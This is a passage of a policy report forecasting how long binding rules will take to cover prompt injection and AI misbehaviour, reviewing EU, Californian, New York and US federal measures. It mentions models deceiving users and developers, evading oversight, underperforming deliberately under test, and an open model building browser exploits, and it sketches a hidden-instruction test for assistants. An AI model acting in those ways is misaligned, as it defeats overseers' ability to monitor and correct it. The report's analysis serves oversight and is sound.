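The researchers then scored each concern by multiplying its likelihood, from 1 to 5, by its severity, from 1 to 4. Their main measure, the "compliance-security gap", is the share of concerns they rated high or extremely high. It was 69% for NIST's framework, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the British toolkit. The study's summary describes the 69% as the share of identified risks that NIST's framework leaves unaddressed, but all 136 concerns are gaps by definition. The percentages show only how serious the researchers considered those gaps.

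The figures also contradict each other. One table lists 78 concerns for ALTAI and 28 for NIST's framework, while another reverses these numbers. A later passage puts NIST's gap at 56% instead of 69%. The study's counts of high-rated concerns are 19 out of 30 (63%) for the toolkit, and 49 out of 78 (63%) and 17 out of 28 (61%) for the other two frameworks, so the ranking almost disappears.

The researchers acknowledge that they had only four experts, that the risk ratings were subjective, and that the method assumed organisations carried out every recommendation perfectly. They also point out that the toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as security standards, although some organisations use them that way. The examples of vague wording are useful, but the percentages shouldn't guide anybody's choice of framework.

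### The European rule on attacks

The European Union's AI Act, dated 13 June 2024, contains the clearest written requirement against attacks on AI. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". The lag from attack to written rule is therefore 12.0 years for data poisoning and 10.5 years for adversarial examples.

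Article 15 does not mention prompt injection. A lawyer could fit it under adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". On that reading the writing lag is 1.8 years, one of the shortest in this report. But a model that obeys a planted sentence is following instructions as it normally does, which is different from misclassifying an image. The draft standard for Article 15 also treats threats to generative models separately from adversarial attacks. The narrower reading, which excludes prompt injection, therefore seems better, and on that reading prompt injection is still not covered after 4.2 years.

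Article 15 binds companies that supply high-risk systems in the EU, wherever they are based. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of such systems, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses people for loans. An assistant that reads someone's email is an obvious target for prompt injection but normally isn't a high-risk system, so Article 15 wouldn't cover the assistant even if it named the attack.

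Companies were supposed to comply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force six days before the first original deadline. If the December 2027 date holds, the binding lag will be about 14 years for altered inputs and 15.4 years for poisoning.

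The amending law gives late standards as one reason for the change. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows how late they were. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on how companies should manage the quality of their AI systems. In the earlier cases a committee usually finished its rule and then gave industry time to comply, but here the legislature set the compliance date first and had to move it when the standards weren't ready.

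Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gained time, and that its amendment left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Someone who thinks the demands are reasonable can still agree that the EU only gained time, since the extra sixteen months help only if the standards are ready by the end of them.

The relevant standard for attacks is CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*. It reached the public comment stage on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was open for comment until 15 July, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. The draft has five sub-clauses each on data poisoning and model poisoning, covering how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them. It has only one clause, about a page long, on threats to generative models.

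This draft is the best candidate for a working test. It has clauses on testing for resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, "red-team" exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. It also lets a company replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in its documents. That is sensible while defences are immature, but it makes it harder to fail a company.

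Even if a good test exists, few independent assessors may use it. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, the supplier assesses its own system. Outside assessors mainly check biometric systems and AI in products that already need third-party approval. Similarly, smaller merchants who fill in a PCI DSS questionnaire are assessing themselves.

Existing systems get an exemption too. If a company has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. AI companies tend to revise their products often, so the exemption may run out sooner than it would for a car, and this gives them a reason to describe each revision as minor.

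The same amending law shows that the EU can move quickly. Its ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the law was signed. The ban also covers systems not built for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and the company lacks reasonable safeguards, including against users who try to get round them. European law therefore already addresses users who manipulate a model into ignoring its limits, though only for this type of output. Legislators could describe the forbidden result in plain words, without first agreeing on a technical standard.

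### The European rules for the most capable models

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to evaluate them and to carry out and document adversarial testing, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to activemind.legal's *Article 55*. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

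Article 55 does not mention deception or any other model behaviour. It requires developers to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write any for these models. The American standard for encryption chips has the same gap, because its list of approved tests is empty. The European duty has more force, since a developer that did no adversarial testing would clearly be in breach, but the AI Office has no agreed test procedure that a model can fail.

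The detail is in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign it agree to assess four risks in every model with systemic risk, including loss of control. The code links that risk to deception, evading human oversight and resisting changes to the model's goals. Signatories must also guard against models that deliberately do badly in evaluations and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. Most leading developers signed, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

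The code counts here as guidance because developers can decline to sign it. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, but it doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. Until July 2026 the Commission could have approved the code by a formal act and given it general validity throughout the EU. The amending law removed that power on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect".

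The Act's ban on harmful manipulation and deception, in force since February 2025, applies to all AI systems but targets those that distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. It wouldn't normally cover a model that conceals a rule violation from its user, as GPT-4 did in the simulation. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 also generally excludes research and testing before release from the Act. Developers are most likely to notice dangerous behaviour during that period.

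### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is more explicit about what models might do. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, so it doesn't cover a model that reaches the same abilities with less computing power. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

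The California law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the listed causes is a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the possibility that one of them gets around oversight. The California law goes further than the European one on this point.

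Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency. Critical safety incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in evaluations designed to provoke it, such as Apollo's simulations, so results like Apollo's would not trigger a report. The exception is reasonable, because otherwise companies would have to report their own successful tests.

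SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, publish a summary of the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It prescribes no test, so developers choose the methods and thresholds themselves, and no laboratory can declare that a model has failed. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, for example if a company ignores its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026. It now largely follows California's law, covering the same large developers and leaving the choice of tests to them. The most important difference is that developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act is not yet binding, as it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

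### How Washington withdrew two models without a standard

The federal government acted faster than either state in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The order states that it doesn't create a licensing requirement.

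On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result works like a licensing system, regardless of the order's wording.

The withdrawal was binding, but it doesn't fit any of the five stages after recognition. To stop a company from supplying a product, a government needs a legal power and a decision to use it, and neither has to include a technical standard. Export-control law gives the government broad power over what leaves the country, and Congress didn't write it to deal with prompt injection or deceptive models. The government didn't have to wait for a committee to define a danger or for laboratories to agree on a pass mark.

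The Jeep recall of 2015 also relied on a general power instead of a specific rule, but it concerned a flaw that researchers had demonstrated, and the regulator published a file on it. The Information (2026) reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not release details of the framework for testing AI models. Another developer therefore can't check in advance whether its model would pass, and outsiders can't judge whether the government is looking for the right dangers.

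Although participation in the framework is officially voluntary, a developer that has seen a competitor lose two products for 19 days has a strong reason to cooperate. Cooperation may well make some releases safer, but it doesn't produce a written requirement that would stay in force if policy changed, or a test whose results anyone else can reproduce.

### Both groups by stage

The table shows each date and the number of years since recognition. A plus sign again marks a censored stage, counted up to December 2026. The European code of practice counts as the first guidance on model behaviour, although some developers had already published their own safety policies.

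SB 53 counts as a written requirement for two of the four kinds of behaviour. This is generous, because it obliges only the largest developers to act, and only where a catastrophe is possible. If SB 53 is excluded, those two cases are censored as well. The European ban on manipulation and the American export controls don't count, because neither contains a clause on the behaviour in question.

| | Recognition date | First guidance | Written requirement | Compliance deadline | Working test |
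|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks on AI systems** | | | | | |
| Altered inputs | Dec 2013 | Oct 2019 (5.9) | Jun 2024, EU (10.5) | 12.9+ (planned for Dec 2027) | 12.9+ |
| Poisoned training data | Jun 2012 | Oct 2019 (7.3) | Jun 2024, EU (12.0) | 14.4+ (planned for Dec 2027) | 14.4+ |
| Prompt injection | Sep 2022 | Aug 2023 (0.9) | 4.2+ | 4.2+ | 4.2+ |
| **Behaviour of the model** | | | | | |
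| Deceiving users | Nov 2023 | Jul 2025 (1.7) | 3.0+ | 3.0+ | 3.0+ |
| Acting against instructions | Nov 2023 | Jul 2025 (1.7) | Sep 2025, California (1.9) | Jan 2026 (2.1) | 3.0+ |
| Deceiving developers | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 (0.6) | Sep 2025, California (0.8) | Jan 2026 (1.1) | 2.0+ |
| Performing differently under test | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 (0.6) | 2.0+ | 2.0+ | 2.0+ |

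## How long might binding AI safety standards take, and how much will AI change meanwhile?

Prompt injection has been public for 4.2 years, and none of the main AI laws names it yet. The fifteen historical cases give a rough idea of when a binding rule might arrive. The method is to choose past cases that resemble the new one, add their lags to the date the new one was recognised, and discard any past case that was further along after the same length of time. The forecast dates below are this report's own estimates, based on few cases and a judgement about which ones are comparable.

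### Prompt injection

Prompt injection most resembles the attacks in the payment-card standard, especially SQL injection, which also exploits software that mixes instructions with data. The card cases took between 3.7 years (SSL 3.0) and 8.9 years (WEP) to reach a compliance deadline. The upper end rises to 9.5 years if the count for SQL injection runs to June 2008, when merchants also had to protect existing websites. With the same range of lags, counted from September 2022, a deadline for prompt injection would fall between mid-2026 and early 2032.

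Mid-2026 passed without a rule, so the lower end of the forecast was wrong. TLS 1.0 is also no longer a good guide. Its deadline came after 6.8 years, but the Council published the clause after only 3.6 years, and prompt injection still has no clause after 4.2 years. The remaining card cases took between 5.4 and 9.5 years, which moves the forecast to between early 2028 and early 2032.

That is still optimistic, because the card companies could impose a clause by contract on everyone who handled card data, and nobody has that power over everyone who builds software on a language model. Using all fifteen cases is more cautious. Four of them (SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0, SHA-1 and default passwords in California) already had a written requirement after 4.2 years, so the table below applies the Kaplan–Meier estimate to the other eleven. It assumes that the EU keeps its December 2027 deadline for default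 passwords.

| Prompt injection (this report's estimates) | One chance in four by | Even chance by | Three chances in four by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | September 2028 (6.0 years) | October 2030 (8.1) | April 2037 (14.6) |
| Compliance deadline | April 2030 (7.6) | November 2033 (11.2) | August 2037 (14.9) |
| Working test | May 2030 (7.7) | late 2033 or later | no estimate |

The forecast for a working test is the weakest. Whether a test exists is clear in only eight of the eleven cases, and four of those have none, so the estimated probability never reaches 75%. Based on the testing lags alone, the probability would reach 50% in August 2031. But an auditor can't fail anyone before the compliance deadline, so the earliest plausible date is late 2033.

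With eleven cases, each one counts for nine percentage points, so the choice of cases matters a great deal. If the power and timing attacks on chips are left out because checking for them takes special equipment, the date by which a compliance deadline has an even chance moves earlier, to August 2031. If the two older attacks on AI, altered inputs and poisoned training data, are added, the date moves later, to autumn 2036, because those attacks will have waited about 14 and 15 years if the EU's current dates hold. The first change is easier to defend than the second, since few products in 2013 used image classifiers that anyone would have wanted to fool, whereas companies were connecting language models to email and web pages soon after researchers described prompt injection.

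Counting from the first guidance instead of the first publication gives a partial check. For cars, medical devices and default passwords in Britain and the EU, the binding text came 4.4 to 8.2 years after the first guidance. OWASP published its list with prompt injection at the top in August 2023, so the same intervals would put a written requirement between early 2028 and late 2031. This agrees with the table, which is some reassurance, although these four cases are also among the eleven.

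### A model that performs differently under test

For models that deliberately do worse in tests, the clock started with Apollo Research's report of December 2024. No binding rule names this behaviour yet, so all three dates are still open. Only two years have passed, and just three of the fifteen historical cases had a written requirement by then (SSL 3.0, SHA-1 and default passwords in California). The other twelve give these dates:

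| Performing differently under test (this report's estimates) | One chance in four by | Even chance by | Three chances in four by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | mid-2030 (5.5 years) | early 2032 (7.2) | mid-2039 (14.6) |
| Compliance deadline | autumn 2031 (6.8) | late 2033 (8.9) | late 2039 (14.9) |
| Working test | summer 2032 (7.7) | late 2033 or later | no estimate |

The dates for a written requirement and a compliance deadline are probably too late. California adopted clauses on two other kinds of model behaviour within 0.8 and 1.9 years of the behaviours being recognised, and the clauses took effect three months after the governor signed them. None of the fifteen older cases reached a compliance deadline in less than 3.3 years. A legislature that already has such a law could add another behaviour to it in a single session, and the European code of practice already calls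 for developers to guard against models that deliberately do badly in evaluations. An even chance of a written requirement by about 2029 therefore seems reasonable, with a compliance deadline within a year of it. This adjustment is a judgement based on one state's law, not a calculation.

No comparable evidence supports an earlier date for a working test. California's law lets developers choose the tests, and a quick amendment would probably do the same.

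### The European timetable as a check

The European AI standards show that official schedules can be unreliable. The Commission's request of May 2023 allowed about two years. After the standards bodies missed two deadlines, their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an "exceptional package of measures" to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked the responsible committee to form a small group of experts already active in the work and let it finish six of the most delayed drafts. In December 2025, the European trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) described a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments.

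The new target was closer, but the draft standard on attacks is due for publication on 12 January 2027, twelve days after the target quarter ends. Several other standards may not arrive until April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. If so, work planned for two years will have taken almost four. The Commission is drafting interim guidelines in case the standards aren't ready when the law starts to apply. These would give companies something to follow, but not the agreed tests that the standards should contain.

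Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry group called the AIQI Consortium, was one of the better forecasters. Once the programme had fallen behind, Smith predicted that the standards were unlikely to be adopted before 2026. Smith cited the number and complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards bodies, the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European committees in memory, and requirements in the Act that no international standard covered. Smith also described heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. Most of these causes would also affect any later standard, including one on prompt injection.

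Four years is not unusually slow for this kind of work, since the UN task force on car security took about three and a half years to produce one regulation. The original schedule was unusually short. Doubling it would have given roughly the right date, though one programme is weak evidence for a general rule. If the Commission asked for a standard on prompt injection in early 2027 and the work again took four years, the standard would be ready in early 2031. That is close to the date in the first table for an even chance of a written requirement, but the standard would still need a law to make it binding.

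### How far AI could move during the wait

A delay of several years matters more when the technology changes quickly, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a measure of how quickly AI does. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score per model. No single benchmark works for long, because early models fail nearly every problem on it and later ones solve nearly all of them. The index gets round this by linking benchmarks of different difficulty through the models that took several of them. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

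expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the published results, so a good score on a hard benchmark raises a model's rating more than the same score on an easy one. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful.

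The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, it would rise about 52 points in 3.7 years, the shortest binding lag among the card cases, and about 84 points in six years. For scale, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous one.

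The smaller figure has a precedent. GPT-4 scored 126 when it came out in March 2023, and the frontier gained 48 points in the 3.7 years between then and the November 2026 record. If a standard followed an attack as quickly as the rule on SSL 3.0 did, AI would therefore change about as much between the start of work on the standard and its arrival as it did over those 3.7 years. The larger figure has no precedent in Epoch AI's data.

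### Why the trend may not hold for six years

Epoch AI fitted the trend of 14 points a year to only 13 models, released over 21 months, so a six-year projection extends more than three times as far as the data. The pace has also changed before. Models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, which would add 36 points over six years instead of 84. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on somewhat older data and a different method, was that progress sped up in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15.

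Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier AI models and tested how well it predicted later ones. Two straight lines, one for each type of model, did best overall on three of the four measures, but several accelerating curves also did well, so the researchers could not determine a growth rate. They judged the curves mainly on forecasts six months ahead, and curves that nearly match over six months can be very far apart after six years.

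The same study found the speed-up mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. A fourth measure, which gave models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. The index may therefore overstate progress on tasks whose results are hard to check, which include many of the tasks that worry regulators.

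Converting index points into task lengths gives another reason for caution. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of that horizon when the index was new. At that rate, a gain of 52 points is about ten doublings, or a factor of about a thousand. A gain of 84 points is a factor of over 100,000, which would stretch a one-hour task to some 57 years of full-time work. Nobody could build or check a test for tasks of that length, so the conversion is meaningless for a gain of 84 points.

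Progress could also be faster than the trend. On 12 November 2026, the trend line was at 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174 for the next record model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the score is "just one data point".

### Is progress itself speeding up?

More substantial evidence of acceleration comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement,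 which used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may have occurred because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Epoch AI's list of reasoning models puts Anthropic's first one in February 2025, so more than half of METR's baseline period falls in the slower era before then. Some of the doubling may therefore be the change that Epoch AI had already found.

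METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing in the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

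If the whole field moved at twice Epoch AI's trend, it would gain 168 points during a six-year wait. One company's internal data are not enough to forecast that, but they do make the 84 points expected from the trend look less like an upper limit.

The price of using AI has fallen faster still. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell by about 47% a quarter over three years, or roughly thirteenfold a year. That is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall, of five- to tenfold a year. It also cites earlier work that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another, so the rate depends heavily on the task.

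In an experiment by Epoch AI, GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, used published security fixes for Firefox to build working attacks on versions that had not yet received them. It succeeded against six versions, in a sealed test environment, for about $1,000 each. If prices keep falling thirteenfold a year, the same attack will cost about $77 after one year and 8 cents after 3.7 years. The lower estimates of the price decline give between 20 cents and $2.60 after 3.7 years. Lower prices also help defenders, since a software company could use such a model to find its own flaws first. But a rule written while an attack is expensive may take effect only when almost anyone can afford the attack.

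### What could make the wait shorter

Few companies make the most capable models, and most of them run their models on their own computers, so they can change a model for every user at once. By contrast, retailers had to replace WEP equipment shop by shop, and car makers had to redesign vehicles. In the eleven historical cases whose deadline has passed, the median time between the text and the deadline was 1.7 years. California's AI rules allowed three months. If other AI rules did the same, the typical binding lag would shrink by about a year and a half.

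This helps more with a model's own behaviour than with prompt injection. Far more companies give models access to email, files or payments than train models, and each decides what its assistant may do. The developer of a model like GLM 5.3 also cannot update copies that other people have already downloaded.

Regulators also have more legal power now than the FDA had when it first wrote guidance on medical devices. The European AI Office can already fine developers of the most capable models for failing to do adversarial testing. If courts or regulators decided that prompt injection counts as an adversarial example under Article 15 of the AI Act, high-risk systems would have to resist it from December 2027, only 5.2 years after the attack was recognized. This is a real possibility, and the clearest way the forecast above could prove too late. The requirement would still not cover ordinary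 email assistants, and the EU could postpone the date again.

AI could help write the rules. A model can compare drafts, sort thousands of comments, produce test cases and attack another model around the clock. If AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic as much as METR thinks, standards bodies would probably gain something too. How much they gain depends on which part of their work takes the most time. The measures that CEN and CENELEC chose in 2025 were a smaller drafting group and time limits on comments, which suggests that reaching agreement was a larger obstacle than writing the text.

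Faster drafting would not necessarily help a standard keep up with AI progress. Suppose AI cuts the wait for a standard from six years to three but also doubles the pace of progress from 14 to 28 index points a year. AI would still advance 84 points before the standard takes effect, the same as with the longer wait and slower pace.

### What could make it longer

Tests are the most likely source of extra delay. The American standard for encryption chips has waited for a list of approved tests since 2020, even though the physical quantities to be measured are easy to define. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research have become harder to measure as models improve. According to Understanding AI, METR estimates a model's ability from the tasks it can and can't do, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved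 some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability.

People with the same evidence can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and METR, with access to non-public data, reviewed the company's judgement of its July 2026 models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A working test has to settle such disagreements, because it must be possible to fail it. This is harder for models that perform differently under test, since the laboratory has to find out whether the model could have done better.

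Some tests don't require a full measure of an AI system's ability. To test for prompt injection, a laboratory can hide instructions in a thousand web pages and count how often an assistant follows them. It could also score the effort each successful attack takes, as smart-card laboratories do. So the difficulty of measuring ability doesn't rule out an early test for prompt injection. But it is a good reason to expect a test for deliberate underperformance to come well after the law, possibly with a longer delay than in most of the historical cases.

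The lack of a complete fix for prompt injection could also delay the written requirement. The closest precedent is power analysis, which also has only partial defences and had a writing lag of 19.6 years. But a fix doesn't guarantee speed, since SQL injection had one and still took six years. A committee could also write a rule on what an assistant may do without a person's approval, which wouldn't depend on making the model itself resistant to prompt injection.

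Political disagreement has already delayed the European rules by sixteen months. CADE reports that some governments responded to the late standards by calling for a freeze on parts of the AI Act. A government that wants weaker rules can use the next delay in the same way. In the United States, officials have kept the details of their testing framework for AI models private, so other countries and standards bodies can't build on it. Politics can also speed up rules, as it did with the EU's ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, but voters could easily understand that harm. A hidden instruction in a web page that makes an assistant forward someone's email is harder to explain, at least until it has happened to many people.

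## What would shorten the delay, and how could the rules still fail?

The forecast is an even chance of a binding rule on prompt injection by late 2033 if rule-makers work at their usual pace. They have sometimes worked faster by applying a general duty to a new attack, referring to a list that someone else updates, or using the government's power as a buyer. They can also require companies to keep revising their defences, which NIST now recommends for AI.

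### A general duty that names no attack

In February 2002, a visitor to the website of Guess, an American clothing company, used SQL injection to read customers' card numbers. PCI DSS did not exist yet, and no federal law mentioned the attack. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it announced a settlement with Guess under that ban in June 2003, 18 months before the card companies' clause on SQL injection.

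The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc*, relies on two promises in the company's privacy policy. The first was that customers' information was stored "in an unreadable, encrypted format at all times". The FTC called this false because the website's program turned the data into readable text, so anyone who could change the program's commands could read the card numbers. The second was that the site had security measures against loss and misuse. The FTC read this as a promise of reasonable measures, and argued that measures aren't reasonable if they ignore an attack the company should have expected.

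To show that Guess should have expected it, the FTC pointed out that experts had warned about attacks on web applications since at least 1997. Free protective measures had been available since 1998, and reports of successful attacks began in 2000. (The 1997 warnings concerned web attacks in general, so they don't change the recognition date for SQL injection.)

Both charges depended on what Guess had told its customers. A shop that said nothing about security would have given the FTC no false statement to challenge. The agency used the same reasoning against the pet-supplies chain Petco, in what the FTC called its fifth case over security promises. In 2005 it went further and charged the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club with unfair practices, a charge that doesn't require a promise. To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't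 outweighed by benefits.

Companies object that a duty to be "reasonable" doesn't tell them in advance what to do. The Guess settlement gave them little guidance. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the company had to write a security programme, put an employee in charge, test its safeguards regularly and adjust them when circumstances changed. An outside professional had to assess the programme every two years, and the order was to last twenty years. None of these duties mentions a specific attack. No court examined the reasoning either, because Guess settled without admitting anything.

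Courts have since ruled both ways on this objection. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC proceed against the hotel company Wyndham, which hackers had broken into three times. The judges held that Wyndham was entitled to fair warning that the law could cover its conduct, but not to a list of required measures. By then the FTC had published a guide with lessons from more than 50 cases. NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* cites both the guide and the ruling. In 2018, however, another appeals court threw out an order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order's demand for a "reasonable" security programme was too vague to enforce. The Guess order had much the same wording. Regulators can therefore hold a company responsible for weak security without a specific rule, but they may need to be specific when they order it to improve.

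The FTC could use this power against AI companies today, since many of them make public promises about safety and security. Prompt injection has been well known for years, so a company could hardly call it unforeseeable. But in the Guess and Petco cases the FTC stressed that simple defences were available, and prompt injection has none. The agency would have a better case against a company that let its assistant forward private email without asking the user, because that is easy to prevent.

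A general duty is quicker than a specific clause, but it usually takes effect after someone has been harmed. The settlement with Guess came 16 months after the intrusion and four and a half years after the Phrack article. A duty that depends on promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. California's AI law has the same weakness, because a developer can reduce the risk of a fine by promising less in its safety framework.

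### A list that somebody else updates

The first PCI DSS both referred merchants to OWASP's list of web flaws and copied its ten headings. When OWASP changes its list, merchants who follow the reference see the new version, but the copied headings stay the same until PCI DSS itself is revised.

When a standard copies a list, the copy changes only when the committee revises it. OWASP added cross-site request forgery to its list in 2007, but the card standard's printed list didn't include it until October 2008. A binding reference to OWASP's current list would have shortened the delay by more than a year. The standard's 2004 reference was too weak to do this because it asked for guidelines "such as" OWASP's, so merchants could follow others, including older ones.

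If a rule refers to the current version of a list, it also drops duties automatically when items leave the list. In 2007 OWASP removed buffer overflows and denial of service from its top ten to make room for other flaws, although both were still serious problems. Merchants bound only by the current list would no longer have had to address either one, without any decision by the card companies.

Visa also tried leaving the updates to merchants. Under Requirement 6.2, merchants had to look out for newly discovered flaws and update their own standards accordingly. In theory this covered every new attack at once, but auditors had no common list to check the results against.

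When a law refers to a current list, the body that maintains the list can change people's legal duties without a vote. American federal regulations avoid this by adopting only a particular edition of an outside document, so every update needs a new decision. States have more freedom. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) discusses an Ohio law that favours businesses that adopt controls such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. When a recognised framework changes, businesses have a year to catch up. This is a sensible compromise because the new edition applies automatically but gives businesses time to adapt.

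The arrangement also depends on the quality of the list. Choi argued in a podcast (Rozenshtein, Choi and Patja, 2024) that the widespread faith in NIST as the setter of cybersecurity standards is misplaced. OWASP's volunteers work quickly, but some work for companies that sell protection against the flaws they rank.

The time saved could be large for AI. OWASP published its first list for language-model applications in August 2023. If a law in force in 2022 had required companies to deal with all the items on OWASP's current lists within a year of their being listed, the deadline for prompt injection would have been August 2024, 1.9 years after the attack was named. The law would have needed wording broad enough to cover new lists as well as revisions of the old one. It would also have needed to explain what "dealing with" an attack means when no complete fix exists, because OWASP's list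 was not meant to define that.

### Government purchasing and the software attestations

In December 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 organisations had installed the update, including several federal departments. Customers had no practical way to detect the code, because it arrived in a genuine update signed by SolarWinds.

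The US government responded as a customer, by restricting which software its agencies could use. Following an executive order of May 2021, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies in September 2022 to use only software whose maker had attested to following secure development practices based on NIST's guidance. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* reports that the White House approved a standard attestation form in March 2024. Agencies had to collect the form for critical software by June of that year and for other software by September.

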